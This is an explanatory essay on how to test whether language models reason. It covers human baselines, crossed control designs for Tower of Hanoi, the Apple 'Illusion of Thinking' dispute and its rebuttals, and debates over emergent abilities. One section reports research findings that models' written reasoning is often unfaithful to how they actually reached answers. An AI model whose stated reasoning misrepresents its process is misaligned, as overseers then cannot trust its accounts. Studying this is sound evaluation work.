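- Tools: paper, movable pieces and a computer that rejects illegal moves all count as help, just as Python does for a model.
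- Incentives: people need a reason to try hard on every item. Paying $5 per solved task within a fixed 90 minutes, as ARC Prize did, rewards people for skipping the hard ones, as the LessWrong post points out.
- Scoring: if one illegal move fails the model, it also fails the person.

Giving people and models the same instructions can change the conclusion. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) did this for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the instructions were irrelevant, people mostly did the task anyway. A model that does the same may seem to be ignoring what it reads, but this result means its behaviour is not evidence of a special failure to understand.

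With misleading instructions, most models differed from people. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people scored zero on the original task because they answered the question they were asked. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on the original task. Across misleading instructions overall, GPT-4 was the only model whose pattern resembled that of people.

Giving people and models the same information may not be enough for a fair comparison. ARC Prize did this for ARC-AGI-3, but people naturally remember what they were thinking a few moves ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense older text to save room. OpenAI made these measurements on its own model. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied in The Decoder's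 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. That rule is reasonable, and it means part of the earlier gap between people and this model came from the test.

Identical test conditions can still be harder for models than for people, or the reverse. Hu and Frank gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in forms that made more or fewer demands unrelated to the ability being tested. In one comparison, a model either had to write the answer to a number pattern or only had to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The more demanding forms generally lowered scores, and they tended to lower smaller models' scores more. This gap between smaller and larger models was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested.

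A format that has little effect on a large model may therefore be the main reason a small one fails. A tester can check whether this affects a comparison with people by giving both the people and the models a demanding and an undemanding version of each item. Hu and Frank tested models from 2024 or earlier without any fine-tuning, so the size of the effect they found is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

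Readers can judge how well a human comparison matches the AI test only if the report describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, has a checklist that would work equally well for puzzles. It asks how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, how they scored and how their test differed from the AI's. Testers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another point of reference, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. Under this standard, Apple could have left people out of its study but would have had to give a reason. Chollet and colleagues report the number of participants, their pay and the test conditions well, but say little about how they found the 407 people.

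## Using the controls together

A control removes one possible cause of failure. If two causes are each enough to produce the failure, removing only one won't raise accuracy, so unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out the cause that was removed.

In Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, a model that writes the list of 4,095 moves in its thinking and again in its answer needs about 81,900 tokens, which exceeds Apple's 64,000-token budget. If it also gets only 99% of its moves right, it has practically no chance of completing the list without a mistake. The model needs both a bigger budget and perfect moves to succeed, so a tester who tries each fix separately will see it fail both times and wrongly conclude that neither problem matters.

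Some published results suggest that supplying the algorithm and asking for one move at a time may help in combination where neither does alone. Apple supplied the algorithm but asked for the whole list of moves, and accuracy hardly changed. Su and colleagues asked for one move at a time but supplied no strategy, and their models failed on even smaller puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé did both, and o4-mini made few errors on up to 12 disks. But the three experiments used different models, which could also explain the difference.

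A single control can also make the task easier or harder. Asking for code can let the model recall a textbook program, while asking for one move at a time can make it work out how far the solution has got.

### A crossed design for Tower of Hanoi

A crossed design tests every combination of the controls on the same model. For Tower of Hanoi, the tester can vary three things:

- Algorithm: the prompt either includes a rule for choosing the next move and tells the model to follow it, or gives only the rules of the puzzle.
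- Form: the model either gives moves or writes code that a computer runs.
- Division: the model either handles the whole task at once or handles one move at a time.

When the model answers in code, it handles one move at a time by writing a function that takes the current position and the previous move and returns the next move. The tester's software calls this function until the puzzle is solved or the run fails.

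These choices give eight combinations. Testing each one at five sizes, say 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 disks, with 25 samples per size, takes 8 × 5 × 25 = 1,000 runs. All five sizes have solutions, and even the ten-disk list would fit in Apple's budget twice, so a failure can't come from an unsolvable puzzle or a list that is too long. The tester should spread the 25 samples over different wordings and pairs of pegs. An illegal move should end the run in every combination, because letting the model retry a rejected move would give it extra help.

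In 250 of the runs, the model gives one move at a time, and each move takes a separate call. These runs need 97,350 calls in total if they all succeed. The other 750 runs need one call each.

Each cause has a comparison that tests it most directly:

| Compare | Keep the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the algorithm | Moves, one at a time | The model has trouble finding the rule itself |
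| Whole task and one move at a time | Moves, algorithm supplied | Errors build up over a long reply |
| Moves and code | Whole task, algorithm supplied | The model has trouble carrying out a method it has been given |
| With and without the algorithm | Code, whole task | The model can't produce a method, even from memory |
| Program for the whole task and function for one move | Code, no algorithm | The model relies on the textbook program, which prints the whole list from the standard start |

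The design can also reveal causes of failure that hide each other. Suppose that with nine disks, a model never completes the whole list, with or without the algorithm. When it gives one move at a time, it succeeds in 0% of runs without the algorithm and 90% with it. The algorithm therefore helps only when the model gives one move at a time. Statisticians call this an interaction. A tester who changes one thing at a time from the original test would miss it, because neither change helps on its own.

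The tester should look at each combination separately before averaging. In this example, if the model's code always works, the average effect of the algorithm over all four pairs of combinations is 22.5 points, which isn't the effect in any single pair. Small effects will also be hard to detect. When accuracy is around 50%, a score from 25 runs has a standard error of 10 points. The standard error is about 14 points for the difference between two such scores and 20 for an interaction calculated from four.

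The standard program is well known, so a second thousand runs should use an unfamiliar version of the puzzle, such as one with random starting and target positions. The supplied rule must then work from any position.

### What share of the failures a control removes

A gain of 20 percentage points means more when a model fails 25% of the time than when it fails 90% of the time. To account for this, a tester can calculate the share of failures that a control removes:

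*R* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Here *A*₀ is the original accuracy and *A*₁ is the accuracy with the control. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, the failure rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the control removes half the failures. Medical researchers calculate vaccine efficacy the same way, with infections in place of failures. A negative value means the control lowered accuracy.

With 25 runs before and after, that estimate of one half has a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 70%. The runs would show that the control helps but give little information about how much.

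The shares of failures that different controls remove don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose two independent artifacts each spoil 90% of otherwise correct answers, and the model makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is then 1%. Removing either artifact raises accuracy to 10%, which eliminates only about 9% of the failures, but removing both eliminates them all. The shares can also add up to more than 100% when a failure needs two conditions at once. For example, an answer runs out of room only if it is long and the budget is small, so shortening the answer and raising the budget would each remove all the failures of this kind.

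The formula's main weakness is that it counts every improvement as a removed artifact. A prompt that contained the finished solution would remove nearly all the failures without showing why the model failed. Likewise, adding a fourth seat to the River Crossing boat raises accuracy partly because it makes the puzzle easier. The half of the failures that remained in the first example can be called the residual limit only if the control didn't also make the task easier. If it did, the real residual limit is larger.

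One way to check a control is to apply it where the suspected artifact can't occur. If code helps only because models make slips in long lists, it should help much less on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. If it helps just as much there, it must be doing something else as well, such as letting the model search for the solution by computer.

### Reading the pattern of results

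The table below assumes that the tester has already checked the puzzle, the grader and the output budget.

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The whole list fails with or without the algorithm, but single moves succeed when the algorithm is supplied | The model can apply the rule, but errors build up over a long reply |
| Every form fails without the algorithm and succeeds with it | The model can follow the method but doesn't find it |
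| The list fails, but code succeeds on an unfamiliar puzzle that rules out a plain search | The model can work out a method but has trouble carrying it out |
| The list fails, code succeeds on an unfamiliar puzzle, and single moves fail | The model can put the rules into a program but can't choose the moves itself, and long replies aren't the only cause |
| Every form fails across many prompts and items, even single moves with the rule supplied | A reasoning limit is the best explanation for this model at this size |
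| The list fails and code succeeds, but only on the standard puzzle | Undecided: the model may have recalled the program |
| The list fails, and single moves succeed when software rejects illegal ones | Undecided: either the shorter replies or the feedback may have helped |
| No control helps by itself, and nobody has combined them | Undecided: several causes may each be enough |
| Only an easier version succeeds | Undecided: the control may have removed an artifact or just lowered the difficulty |

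In the undecided cases, different explanations predict the same results. A tester can look for such overlaps before running any model, and *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this check. The tester lists the ways a model might behave and writes down how a model behaving each way would answer every planned question. If two such models differ in the ability under study but would give the same answers throughout, no amount of data from the test can tell them apart.

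Luo and colleagues demonstrate this with logic problems in which a model reads some facts and rules and judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Each problem has three versions: the original, one with an edit that changes the right answer, and one with an edit that doesn't. The tester either has the model write a letter for its answer or compares the probabilities the model gives to the three letters. The three answers can be assigned to the letters in six ways, so there are 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 combinations per problem.

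They compare an ideal responder with six imaginary flawed ones. For example, one never changes its answer, another changes it after any edit, and a third works only with some assignments of the letters. On the original problems alone, all seven look identical. With all 36 combinations, each gives a different set of responses. If the tester drops any one of the four components added to the original problem (the relevant edit, the irrelevant edit, the second way of answering and the extra letter assignments), at least one flawed responder becomes indistinguishable from the ideal one.

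But the tester doesn't need all 36 combinations. Luo and colleagues found 26 pairs of combinations that are each enough to tell the ideal responder from the flawed ones. Each pair includes both kinds of edit, both ways of answering and a letter assignment other than the first for the relevant edit, so it covers all four components. A tester with little money for the Tower of Hanoi design could use the same method to choose which of its combinations to run. The result depends on which flawed responders were listed, though, so one that nobody thought of could still pass.

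Their experiments also show how hard it is to rule out every alternative. They first tested two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 24 problems in all 36 forms. The models got 40% of the original questions right. On those questions, they kept their answer after 92% of the irrelevant edits but gave the new correct answer after only 17% of the relevant ones. This suggests that the models ignored the change, but the relevant edits always made the right answer "unknown", so a model that rarely says "unknown" would produce much the same numbers.

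A second experiment, with 48 problems, covered every possible change of answer. The models got 62.0% of the original questions right, but met the full standard only 32.4% of the time. That standard also required a right answer after the relevant edit and an unchanged answer after the irrelevant one. Luo and colleagues take this gap as evidence that accuracy doesn't measure how well a model responds to changes. But a model with a 62% chance of getting each of two unrelated questions right would get both right only 38% of the time, so much of the gap could arise even if the models had no special trouble with changes.

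In the first experiment, only 46% of the models' replies were usable when they had to write a letter, versus 99% when the researchers compared probabilities. Whenever both methods gave usable answers, they agreed. The eight-token limit on written replies may have caused some of the failures. In the second experiment, the researchers restricted the output so that every written answer was valid, and the gap between accuracy and the stricter standard remained.

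Luo and colleagues controlled the answer format and which letter stood for which answer, and two human reviewers agreed on the answers to all 96 edited problems they checked. But the researchers supplied no algorithm, didn't repeat the random draw and gave the models almost no room to reason in writing, so their results are weak evidence about reasoning models.

### A study with few of the controls

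Utsho and colleagues tested six reasoning models on their nine puzzles, each with five or six difficulty levels. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. The average pass rate fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. On Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On Boolean satisfiability, most models failed from the third level on, while GPT-5 Pro still solved the sixth.

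The researchers checked answers with programs and kept the prompt the same at every level. They used only one prompt per puzzle, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and didn't supply algorithms or ask for code. They also don't report how many times they ran each model at each level. Their results therefore fit several rows of the table above, and can't show whether the models failed to find a method or failed to carry it out.

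They also label a reply a "collapse" if it is incomplete or their program can't read it, so some collapses may come from the format or the budget. This matters most for Kimi K2 Thinking, where nearly half of all outcomes were collapses. They chose budgets large enough to avoid cutting off replies at the lower levels and didn't raise them for harder puzzles. They conclude that larger budgets alone don't produce reliable reasoning, but they never tested this by changing the budget.

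Some of the successes may be artifacts too. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the Rubik's Cube at the sixth level, which Utsho and colleagues see as a sign of "exceptional resilience". But their list of inputs shows that the prompt included the turns that scrambled the cube. A model can solve the cube by undoing those turns in reverse order, without tracking the coloured squares. To rule this out, the prompt should show only the scrambled cube.

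Their Checker Jumping grader is also too lenient. It accepts a jump over a checker of either colour, so a list of moves with illegal jumps could pass.

### The chain of thought as further evidence

Two models can give the same wrong list for different reasons, and their written reasoning may show the difference. One may misread a rule, while the other applies it correctly for 100 moves and then loses track of a disk. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about reasoning need this kind of evidence. They define reasoning as a search in which the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the system has found so far. A correct final answer can't show that the model searched in this way, because it might have remembered the answer or used a shortcut.

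Their guide is a proposal and tests no models. It ranks evidence in three levels. At level 0, researchers report only whether the final answers are right. At level 1, they also publish the reasoning but don't test it. At level 2, they check every step, with a program if possible. The guide suggests reporting both the average share of valid steps per solution and the share of solutions in which every step is valid. If ten 100-step solutions each contain one mistake, the first score is 99% and the second is zero. Both scores are useful for Tower of Hanoi, where a simulator can check every move the model writes while thinking.

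The second score fits poorly with the guide's own definition of reasoning. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets no credit for that solution, although noticing and correcting mistakes is an important part of searching. A tester should therefore count corrected and uncorrected errors separately.

Nwadike and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy at several token budgets and reporting the prompt format, sampling settings and tools. They want benchmarks to include a program that generates new problems from held-out seeds, so that testers don't rely on a fixed set that may be in the training data. These recommendations cover the budget control and part of the repetition control described earlier. The protocol doesn't require testers to compare different forms of answer, supply an algorithm or test people. Checking the steps can't replace these controls, since a model may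 reproduce valid steps from a textbook in its training data.

The main objection to reading the chain of thought is that it may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The guide treats faithfulness as something to measure. If the tester changes an important step and the answer changes accordingly, the model was probably using that step.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a large test of this kind on 12 openly available reasoning models, with 7,186 problems in seven areas. They put a flawed argument at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue from there. A model counted as faithful on a problem if its reasoning and answer were consistent, both with and without the flawed argument, and if adding the argument changed the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Models were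 faithful in 24% of cases on programming, 28% on mathematics and 70% on legal questions.

Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the researchers inserted the flawed argument. A model might follow the argument and then give a different answer without explaining why. In two model families, versions with reinforcement learning added to their training were less faithful than versions trained only on example solutions (46% against 60% in one family and 51% against 61% in the other). This is a concern for puzzle studies because reinforcement learning is a common way to train reasoning models.

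Inconsistencies were comparatively rare when the researchers left the thinking alone, so the 49.7% doesn't mean that half of all ordinary reasoning is misleading. The definition is also harsh on a model that points out the flaw and returns to its original conclusion and answer. Most people would call that good reasoning, but the formula counts it as unfaithful because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed.

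Han and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and faithfulness after accounting for differences between models and tasks, so a high score is no reason to trust a model's account of how it got the answer.

For some purposes, a tester doesn't need the chain of thought to be faithful. If a model writes out a correct method for an unfamiliar puzzle while thinking, it can produce that method, whether or not the method led to its final answer. If the method is missing, the tester can't conclude that the model lacks it. The model's own explanation for a failure, such as a claim that the list would be too long, is weaker evidence still, and the tester should check it with a control.

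In Tower of Hanoi, a tester can check whether a model relies on its notes by changing one of them. The tester stops the model partway through its thinking, moves disk 3 to another peg in the last position the model wrote down, and lets it continue. If its next moves fit the altered position, it is using its notes. If they fit the real position, it must be getting the position from somewhere else, perhaps by working it out again from its earlier moves. The test requires a model whose thinking the tester can edit. Han and colleagues found that commercial services often prevent such edits, and that when the researchers put a flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models often took it for something the user had written.

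## How rebuttals claim too much

A rebuttal that attributes a model's failures to a flaw in the test is a causal claim, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim it rebuts. The best-known reply to Apple's study had little such evidence, but many readers accepted it.

### The comment and its two versions

Lawsen dated "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" 10 June 2025, a few days after Apple's paper came out. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 do most of the writing. The first version listed the model as first author, as "C. Opus". The preprint server doesn't allow AI authors, so the second version dropped the name. According to that version's contribution statement, Lawsen supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the River Crossing mistake.

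The two versions differ mainly in how they explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | The whole list so far, at every step | The final list, once |
| How the token count grows | With the square of the number of moves | In proportion to the number of moves |
| Largest puzzle that fits in 64,000 tokens | About 7 disks | 12 or 13 disks |
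| Why models fail at around eight disks | They run out of room | They decide to stop early |
| Conclusion | The length of the answer is the problem, not reasoning | The same |

In the first version of his rebuttal, Lawsen wrote that models collapsed where the budget ran out, and he took this as support for his conclusion. In the second, he concedes that they collapse "well before" the limit and takes this as a sign that they stop on purpose. If collapsing at the limit and collapsing far below it both support the conclusion, then where models collapse is no evidence for it.

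The second version is also inconsistent about how well models track their output limits. Lawsen writes that models recognise when they approach those limits, but also that they may be poorly calibrated about how much they can write. A model that stopped at eight disks because it expected to run out of room would be badly wrong about how much room it had.

According to a footnote, Claude's draft had correctly assumed that the token count grows in proportion to the number of moves, and a human reviewer suggested the quadratic formula. Many readers nevertheless blamed the errors on the AI author. The first version also gave the count as five tokens per move, while its formulas used ten. Even in the second version, the reference to Apple's paper has the preprint number of DeepSeek's paper on R1.

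### A joke that readers took seriously

Lawsen soon said he hadn't meant the piece as research. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes an essay in which he calls it "obvious satire". He realised he had "messed up" after a researcher told him that people regularly submit work of about this quality to conferences. A reader of msukhareva's *On Illusion of Thinking* quotes a post on X in which Lawsen said he had expected the first author's name to show that it was a joke. The Decoder reports that he found the attention "kind of scary".

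Whether he was joking has no bearing on whether the arguments are right. The River Crossing instances he identified are impossible to solve, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed them. The second version corrects a calculation, answers commenters and defends its conclusion, so it was reasonable for readers to take it seriously.

Press reports made the comment sound stronger than it was. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal". The article quotes a model as stopping "to save tokens", but in the reply that Lawsen cites, the model stops "to avoid making this too long". The misquotation gives the model the motive that Lawsen needed to prove. The article also says he concedes that true algorithmic generalisation remains a challenge, but neither version contains that concession. Fudzilla then quoted a sentence from 9to5Mac's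 own summary as Lawsen's words.

VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* reported that asking for code "eliminated the collapse entirely", but Lawsen had tested only one size of one puzzle and called the experiments preliminary.

The confusion over who wrote the comment lasted for months. On 20 November 2025, Shin's write-up for the Austin ML Journal Club still attributed it to Anthropic researchers, which Shin corrected six days later after hearing from a colleague at Anthropic. Shin had also objected that token limits don't fully explain Apple's findings, especially the failures when the prompt supplied the algorithm. That objection is weaker than it looks, because the list of moves is just as long when the model has the algorithm, so a model that lacked room would fail either way. The early wrong moves are much better evidence against Lawsen's explanation.

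### Errors to look for in a rebuttal

A critic may find a real flaw in some items and use it to explain failures on others. Lawsen was right that River Crossing is impossible for six or more pairs in Apple's version, but the models already failed at three pairs, a solvable case. Removing the flawed items and rescoring the rest shows how much of the original result is left.

A critic can also name a possible cause without calculating the size of its effect. In a post that msukhareva quotes, the X user whose screenshot Lawsen cites suggested that random sampling would eventually produce a wrong digit even if each token had a 99.99% chance of being right. With eight disks, the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens, so a model with that accuracy would still complete it 77% of the time. Accuracy per token would have to fall to about 99.93% to reduce success to R1's 18.2%. The user didn't expect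 sampling to explain the whole drop, but the calculation shows how much the size of the effect depends on the assumed error rate. A critic who can't calculate the effect can instead change only the suspected cause and measure how many failures disappear.

The replacement task in a rebuttal may be easier than the original. Lawsen's models could recall a textbook program for Tower of Hanoi, and Gemini could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs by repeating one routine. One way to check is to give the new task to a weaker model. When Song and colleagues let models write code for Tower of Hanoi, the ordinary models got perfect scores along with the reasoning models, so that task can't show that the reasoning models have an ability the others lack.

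When a model solves a puzzle with a scaffold, some of the credit belongs to the software. MAKER finished a puzzle with 20 disks, but its software kept track of the position and held a vote on every move. Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, avoids confusing the two by asking what a whole system can do. The Decoder quotes him as arguing that a model may lack generalised reasoning by Apple's definition, but that a model with a simple code interpreter "definitely can" do it. This is a reason to care less about Apple's result, but it doesn't refute a claim about the model alone. To see what the model contributes, a tester can replace it with a weaker model or a few lines of ordinary code and keep the rest of the system the same.

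Critics sometimes describe a model's failure as a choice. Chan, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests that models write fewer tokens on the largest puzzles because they recognise their limitations and look for alternatives to listing thousands of moves. He calls this, if anything, "evidence of good judgment". That could explain a reply that offers a program instead of a list, but a model with good judgment wouldn't present a list with an early illegal move as a complete solution. If the failures were a choice, most of them should disappear when models are told not to abbreviate.

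Finally, a newer model's success doesn't show that the older one had no limit. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with three pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet might still have been unable to. To find out, researchers can run both models on the original and revised tests. If the old model fails both tests and the new one passes both, the limit was probably real and the new model has overcome it.

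### Marcus's seven replies

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, defended Apple's study in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He answers the objections that people fail too, that the answers are too long, that the first author was an intern, that bigger models might do better, that models can solve the puzzles with code, that the study has only four puzzles, and that its findings aren't new.

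His best reply is about length. He accepts that answers to the largest puzzles would be too long for some models, but points out that eight disks take only 255 moves, which fit easily. Lawsen later conceded the same point in his second version.

On the comparison with people, Marcus replies that we build machines to do what people can't, and that calculators don't make arithmetic errors. That is a good reason to want reliable execution, but a calculator executes flawlessly without reasoning, so flawless execution isn't a good measure of reasoning. Marcus himself notes that conventional programs solve Tower of Hanoi without errors. Apple's results do support his narrower claim that users couldn't trust these models to run an algorithm as the problem grew.

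Marcus is also right that it doesn't matter whether an intern wrote the paper. The first author was a doctoral student who shared lead responsibility with a colleague who has a PhD. The origin of Lawsen's comment shouldn't matter either. Yet in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus emphasizes that the comment was a joke and doesn't mention that it was right about River Crossing. He does refer readers to the mathematical errors and to his earlier argument about eight disks.

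Marcus replies to the point about bigger models that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for a problem. He finds it "ominous" that some models succeed at six disks and collapse by eight, because users would have to test everything. But if a model's error rate per move is constant, its results on small puzzles predict its results on larger ones. A model that solves six disks 90% of the time should solve eight about 65% of the time, and one that solves six 70% of the time should solve eight about 24% of the time. Marcus has a point if a model does much worse than this forecast, but if its results match, a constant error rate is enough to explain the steep fall.

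Marcus welcomes the models' success with code as a win for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, such as logic and programs. He also suspects that models retrieve existing code without understanding it, and msukhareva calls the code almost certainly memorised. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for success on such a famous puzzle, but neither tested that explanation on a puzzle with no published solution. They identified a possible cause but didn't measure its effect. Msukhareva rightly criticises Lawsen's use of a single screenshot for the same mistake.

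She also misreads the comment when she criticises it for assuming that errors are independent and add up over a long answer. Lawsen includes the formula for such errors, but he rejects the argument based on it, saying that models can recognise and adapt to their limitations. A constant error rate fits R1's scores well, so this may be the best explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results, yet both of them dismiss it.

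Marcus answers the objection that four puzzles are too few by saying that Apple's results agree with those of dozens of other papers. Agreement between studies is strong evidence if their possible flaws differ. Apple's four puzzles share a grader design and all require a faultless list in one reply, so they are weaker evidence than four separate studies would be. Marcus also cites a benchmark of business tasks from the software company Salesforce, in which models scored 35% on tasks that took several turns of conversation. That score alone doesn't show whether the models failed at reasoning or for some other reason.

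*Five quick updates* cites LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems chosen to avoid leaked solutions, and states that performance on hard problems drops to zero once researchers control for contamination. But the benchmark's paper reports that the best model, without tools, solved 53% of the medium problems, which were subject to the same precautions. Contamination control alone therefore can't explain the zero. The hard problems are also too difficult for most top human contestants.

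Marcus readily accepts the last objection, that the findings aren't new, but others drew a different lesson from it. Willison (2025), in a post on *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw Apple's study as a more thorough example of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. Chan notes that earlier work had argued both that such limitations exist and that they matter little in practice, so one more paper should change few minds about fundamental limits.

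### From one generation of models to a whole approach

Marcus concludes that Apple's paper is another sign that "scaling is not the answer". In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says systems that can't play Tower of Hanoi with eight disks (he calls them "pegs") won't "solve physics". In *Seven replies*, he asks why anyone would trust them with military strategy or molecular biology.

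If Claude 3.7 Sonnet still couldn't solve River Crossing with three pairs after every control, that would be a limit of one model. To conclude that the whole approach has this limit, Marcus would have to show that the failure comes from something that all such models share and that further development won't remove. A study of a few models from early 2025 can't show this. An argument based on how the models are built might, but it would need its own support.

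A weakness in one generation of models was a poor guide to what the next could do. Gemini later solved River Crossing with three pairs, GPT-5 added far more numbers than R1 in the test by Sinha and colleagues, and the best models overtook the average person on ARC-AGI-2.

These gains don't prove that the approach has no limits. Some of them came partly from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so Marcus could argue that making models bigger wasn't what helped. That would be a fair defence of a claim about size alone, but he would have to say in advance which improvements count as scaling. Otherwise he could attribute every success to something else.

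Another problem with the comparison to physics is that scientific work doesn't obviously require writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake, since researchers use computers and check each other's results. MAKER shows that an unreliable model can be part of a reliable system, but not that a model can do physics.

### Sudden abilities and harsh metrics

An earlier dispute was about sudden successes rather than sudden failures. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On short arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller GPT-3 models scored near zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict a larger model's abilities from today's models.

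Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. As models grow, their loss falls smoothly. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so *p* also rises smoothly. But the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is only about *p*^*L*. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, averages *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

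| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

As models improve, a score that requires the whole answer to be right stays near zero for a while and then climbs quickly, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The same arithmetic makes Tower of Hanoi scores drop quickly as the puzzles grow.

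The researchers tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement appeared gradual. They also used more test problems and found that the smaller models, which had seemed to score zero, were above chance. On a test of 100 problems, a model with 0.5% accuracy usually scores zero.

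The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on those tasks appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. One requires an exact match with the stored answer, and the other gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the second metric with the Brier score, which measures how far the assigned probabilities are from the correct answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing strict metrics.

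This is a better rebuttal than most in the Apple dispute, because the researchers changed the metric but kept the models and tasks the same, and the effect was large enough to explain the jumps. They were also careful to say they weren't claiming that large language models can't have emergent abilities. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI was less careful, and announced the work under the headline "AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage".

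Wei objected on his blog that partial credit can reward answers that aren't useful. A person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is little help even though only one digit is wrong. The gradual metric shows that smaller models were making progress, but it doesn't show that they could add. His objection is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model, though, because a useful ability can appear quickly through steady improvement.

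A later paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), compared models by training loss instead of size. On several benchmarks, including GSM8K, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved. The threshold remained under continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it on those tasks.

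Forecasting also stayed difficult. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by the three researchers behind the "mirage" paper and several colleagues, examined multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on how it divides probability between the right option and the particular wrong ones, and that division is hard to predict from scale. Knowing that the right answer gains probability isn't enough to predict the score, because a wrong option may gain more.

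Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, showed how both sides could be partly right. They trained many small models that differed only in their random seed. On some artificial tasks, a model tended to either learn the skill or fail, with few results in between, and the share of models that succeeded changed gradually with size. A company that trains one large model sees only one such outcome, so its model may suddenly have an ability even though the chance of learning it had been rising slowly.

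The original examples came from models released between 2020 and 2022, and current models easily solve the arithmetic problems that once seemed to require a large model. Developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so plotting scores against the number of parameters captures less of the progress. The criticism of all-or-nothing metrics still holds, but it doesn't explain every jump, and a smoother metric isn't enough to predict when a model will become able to do a task.
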